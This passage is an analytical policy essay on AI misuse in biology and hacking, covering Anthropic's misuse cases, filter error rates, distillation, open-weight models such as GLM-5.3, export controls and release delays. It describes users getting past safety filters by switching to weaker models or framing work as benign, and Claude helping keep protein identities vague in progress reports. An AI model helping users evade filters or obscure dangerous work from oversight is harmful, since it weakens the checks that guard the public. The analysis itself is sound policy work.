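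In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's better models block such work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks they mostly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis. That judgment is plausible, though Anthropic is assessing its own product and cannot know how the researcher would have managed without Claude.

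The filters did not stop the other three projects. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox for a reseller's customer. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but knowing which gene weakens a virus also helps someone who wants to keep it strong. Two more researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. One asked it to keep the identity of some proteins vague in progress reports.

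Anthropic had designed its filters to keep beginners from making known weapons, so the filters were not meant to catch these projects. The company concludes that a filter cannot reliably detect a user's intent in advanced biology and that it is safest to offer such help only to users it has vetted. It banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region rather than for their biology research.

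The cases are good evidence that a closed developer can detect things that nobody would otherwise know about, but weaker evidence that detection stops anyone, since the chikungunya work continued after the ban, with Claude helping to edit the results. The report also covers only users whom Anthropic noticed, and it helps Anthropic, which sells closed models, argue for them.

### What refusals and vetting cost

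Anthropic does not say how many legitimate biologists its filters blocked. The number could be large even if the filters are accurate, because dangerous requests are rare, and any filter for something rare can block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people ask a model about biology and 100 of them are planning something dangerous. A filter that catches 95 percent of those 100 and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everyone else would stop 95 dangerous users and about 10,000 ordinary ones.

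The few available figures fit this picture. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for breaking any of its rules, from those on fraud to those on unsupported regions. That is almost 8,000 a day, far too many to investigate each one as thoroughly as the chikungunya platform.

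Vetting could reduce wrongful refusals. If Anthropic cleared 80 percent of the ordinary users in the example, they would fall from 10,000 to about 2,000. But a credential check favors people at well-known institutions over students, independent researchers and scientists in countries that the company doesn't serve, and those scientists would gain the most from a model that could give them as many explanations as they need. A dangerous user who passed the check would also no longer be stopped by the filters.

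The Claude cases suggest that some people who should be refused access would pass a check of their credentials. These users were working scientists with laboratories and research programs, so confirming only that someone was a real virologist would have let them in. Anthropic wants to combine information about the account and the institution with stored records of what users ask. That would be more reliable, but it would reduce privacy for people who have confidential data or fear their government.

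A model can also gain another model's abilities by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has disrupted further distillation attacks on Claude, from seven laboratories based in China, since its first disclosure in February. It also says its own research found that distilling a leading model can help produce dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges say little about either. If that is right, filters on dangerous answers protect less than Kimi K3's weak hacking results suggested, because general reasoning skill spreads through harmless answers. Anthropic published no figures with this claim, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

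### Weights

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Any restriction on weights therefore has to come before release.

Amodei concedes that the mandatory testing he wants before release would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might, since an AI-assisted biological attack would threaten it too.

Governments have so far tested important open models after their release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, found that it was probably the most capable open model when it came out. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, reported in a July 17 summary that GLM-5.2 may resist attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open models do, but that people who run the model themselves can still get around the safeguards. A test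 like this can warn defenders, but by July it could no longer affect who had the model.

People disagreed about how alarming GLM-5.2 was. *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) reported that it was about as good as one of Anthropic's restricted models at finding certain kinds of software flaws. CAISI judged its overall hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which the public could already use. Both could be right, because finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 managed to take full control of a program in later tests by Anthropic.

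GLM-5.3 did so in 4 percent of the same tasks. On another test, it built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In one session with a smaller version of the model, turning publicly known Chrome flaws into a working attack took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

Z.ai had anticipated some of this and held back the weights when it announced the model in August. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also said that it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service,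 but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

The delay lasted about six weeks at most. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because in July Kimi K3 had not reached the most severe outcome on any of 41 attack tasks, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average. But Kimi K3 is a different model from GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 have since weakened this argument. Anthropic and Z.ai, which are competitors, both describe GLM-5.3 as very capable at hacking, so their dispute is mainly about whether it should be available for anyone to download.

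A developer might be able to release only part of a model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training". The general idea is to confine one kind of knowledge to one part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the public version. In principle, a company could train a single model and give vetted virologists the full version and everyone else the reduced one. Amodei calls such methods promising but reports no results. Dangerous skills that depend on general reasoning would be hard to confine.

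### Export controls and China

Export controls can apply to a model or to the chips used to train it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person, inside or outside the country, use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. American hospitals and laboratories lost access too.

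Four days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 worldwide. The two models were not equally capable, but the contrast shows the limits of controlling access. The American order worked at once because a single company ran the service and obeyed. No comparable order could have withdrawn GLM-5.2, because its developer was in Beijing and its weights were on other people's computers.

Controls on chips act earlier, before a model is trained. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to train models stronger than America's, so denying it American chips would also hold back open models that US law cannot directly restrict. He admits that Chinese companies can partly evade such controls through smuggling and distillation. The controls also restrict far more than dangerous knowledge, because the same chips are used to train models for medicine and translation.

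The Chinese government could stop its own companies from releasing weights, which would have a much larger effect because the best open models now come from China. In July, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness. Many observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, noting that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

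For now the Chinese government has reasons to allow releases. Open models have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and users abroad, and they undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, since the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks hacking against Chinese targets is more likely to change it. If he is right, the first serious attack on a Chinese bank or power company would affect the release of open weights more than supporters of restriction in Washington can.

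### What four to seven months can buy

Keeping a model's weights private delays wide access to its abilities until an open model catches up. AISI estimates that this delay is four to seven months for hacking abilities. Whether that is long enough depends on what defenders have to do in the meantime.

Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in a program that runs on ten million computers. The program's maker needs a month to write a fix, and then half of the computers still without the fix install it each month. These numbers are invented, but software owners tend to install fixes at very different speeds. For comparison, about 11 months passed between the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020 and the first US authorization of a vaccine.

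| | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Computers still without the fix | 1,250,000 (12.5%) | about 156,000 (1.6%) |
| Months left until a vaccine that takes 11 months | 7 | 4 |

For software, even the shorter delay protects most computers, and another three months cuts the number still at risk by seven-eighths. The remaining computers may be in more danger than before, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn that information into an attack. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that shorter lags give defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. In this example, a two-month lag would leave half the computers exposed.

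Neither delay is long enough for a vaccine. Open developers would have to wait another four to seven months just to cover the time until authorization. AISI measured the lag in hacking, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

The comparison still makes the vaccine look better than it should, because the 11 months began when scientists published the genome. Defenders with early access to a closed model can look for the flaws that attackers would later find and fix them, but they cannot start on a vaccine for a virus that nobody has made yet. If an attack came, the 11 months would begin then, no matter how long developers had kept the weights private.

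People defending against biological threats could use a delay in a model's release to build protections that don't depend on which virus is involved, such as stocks of respirators, germ-killing lights and routine sequencing. Building these takes years, but the work carries over from one delay to the next. A respirator that a hospital buys while one model is still closed will also protect its staff when a stronger model comes out. In hacking, less carries over, because each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. Several short delays could therefore add up to a useful one in biology, provided that governments use them to build these protections.
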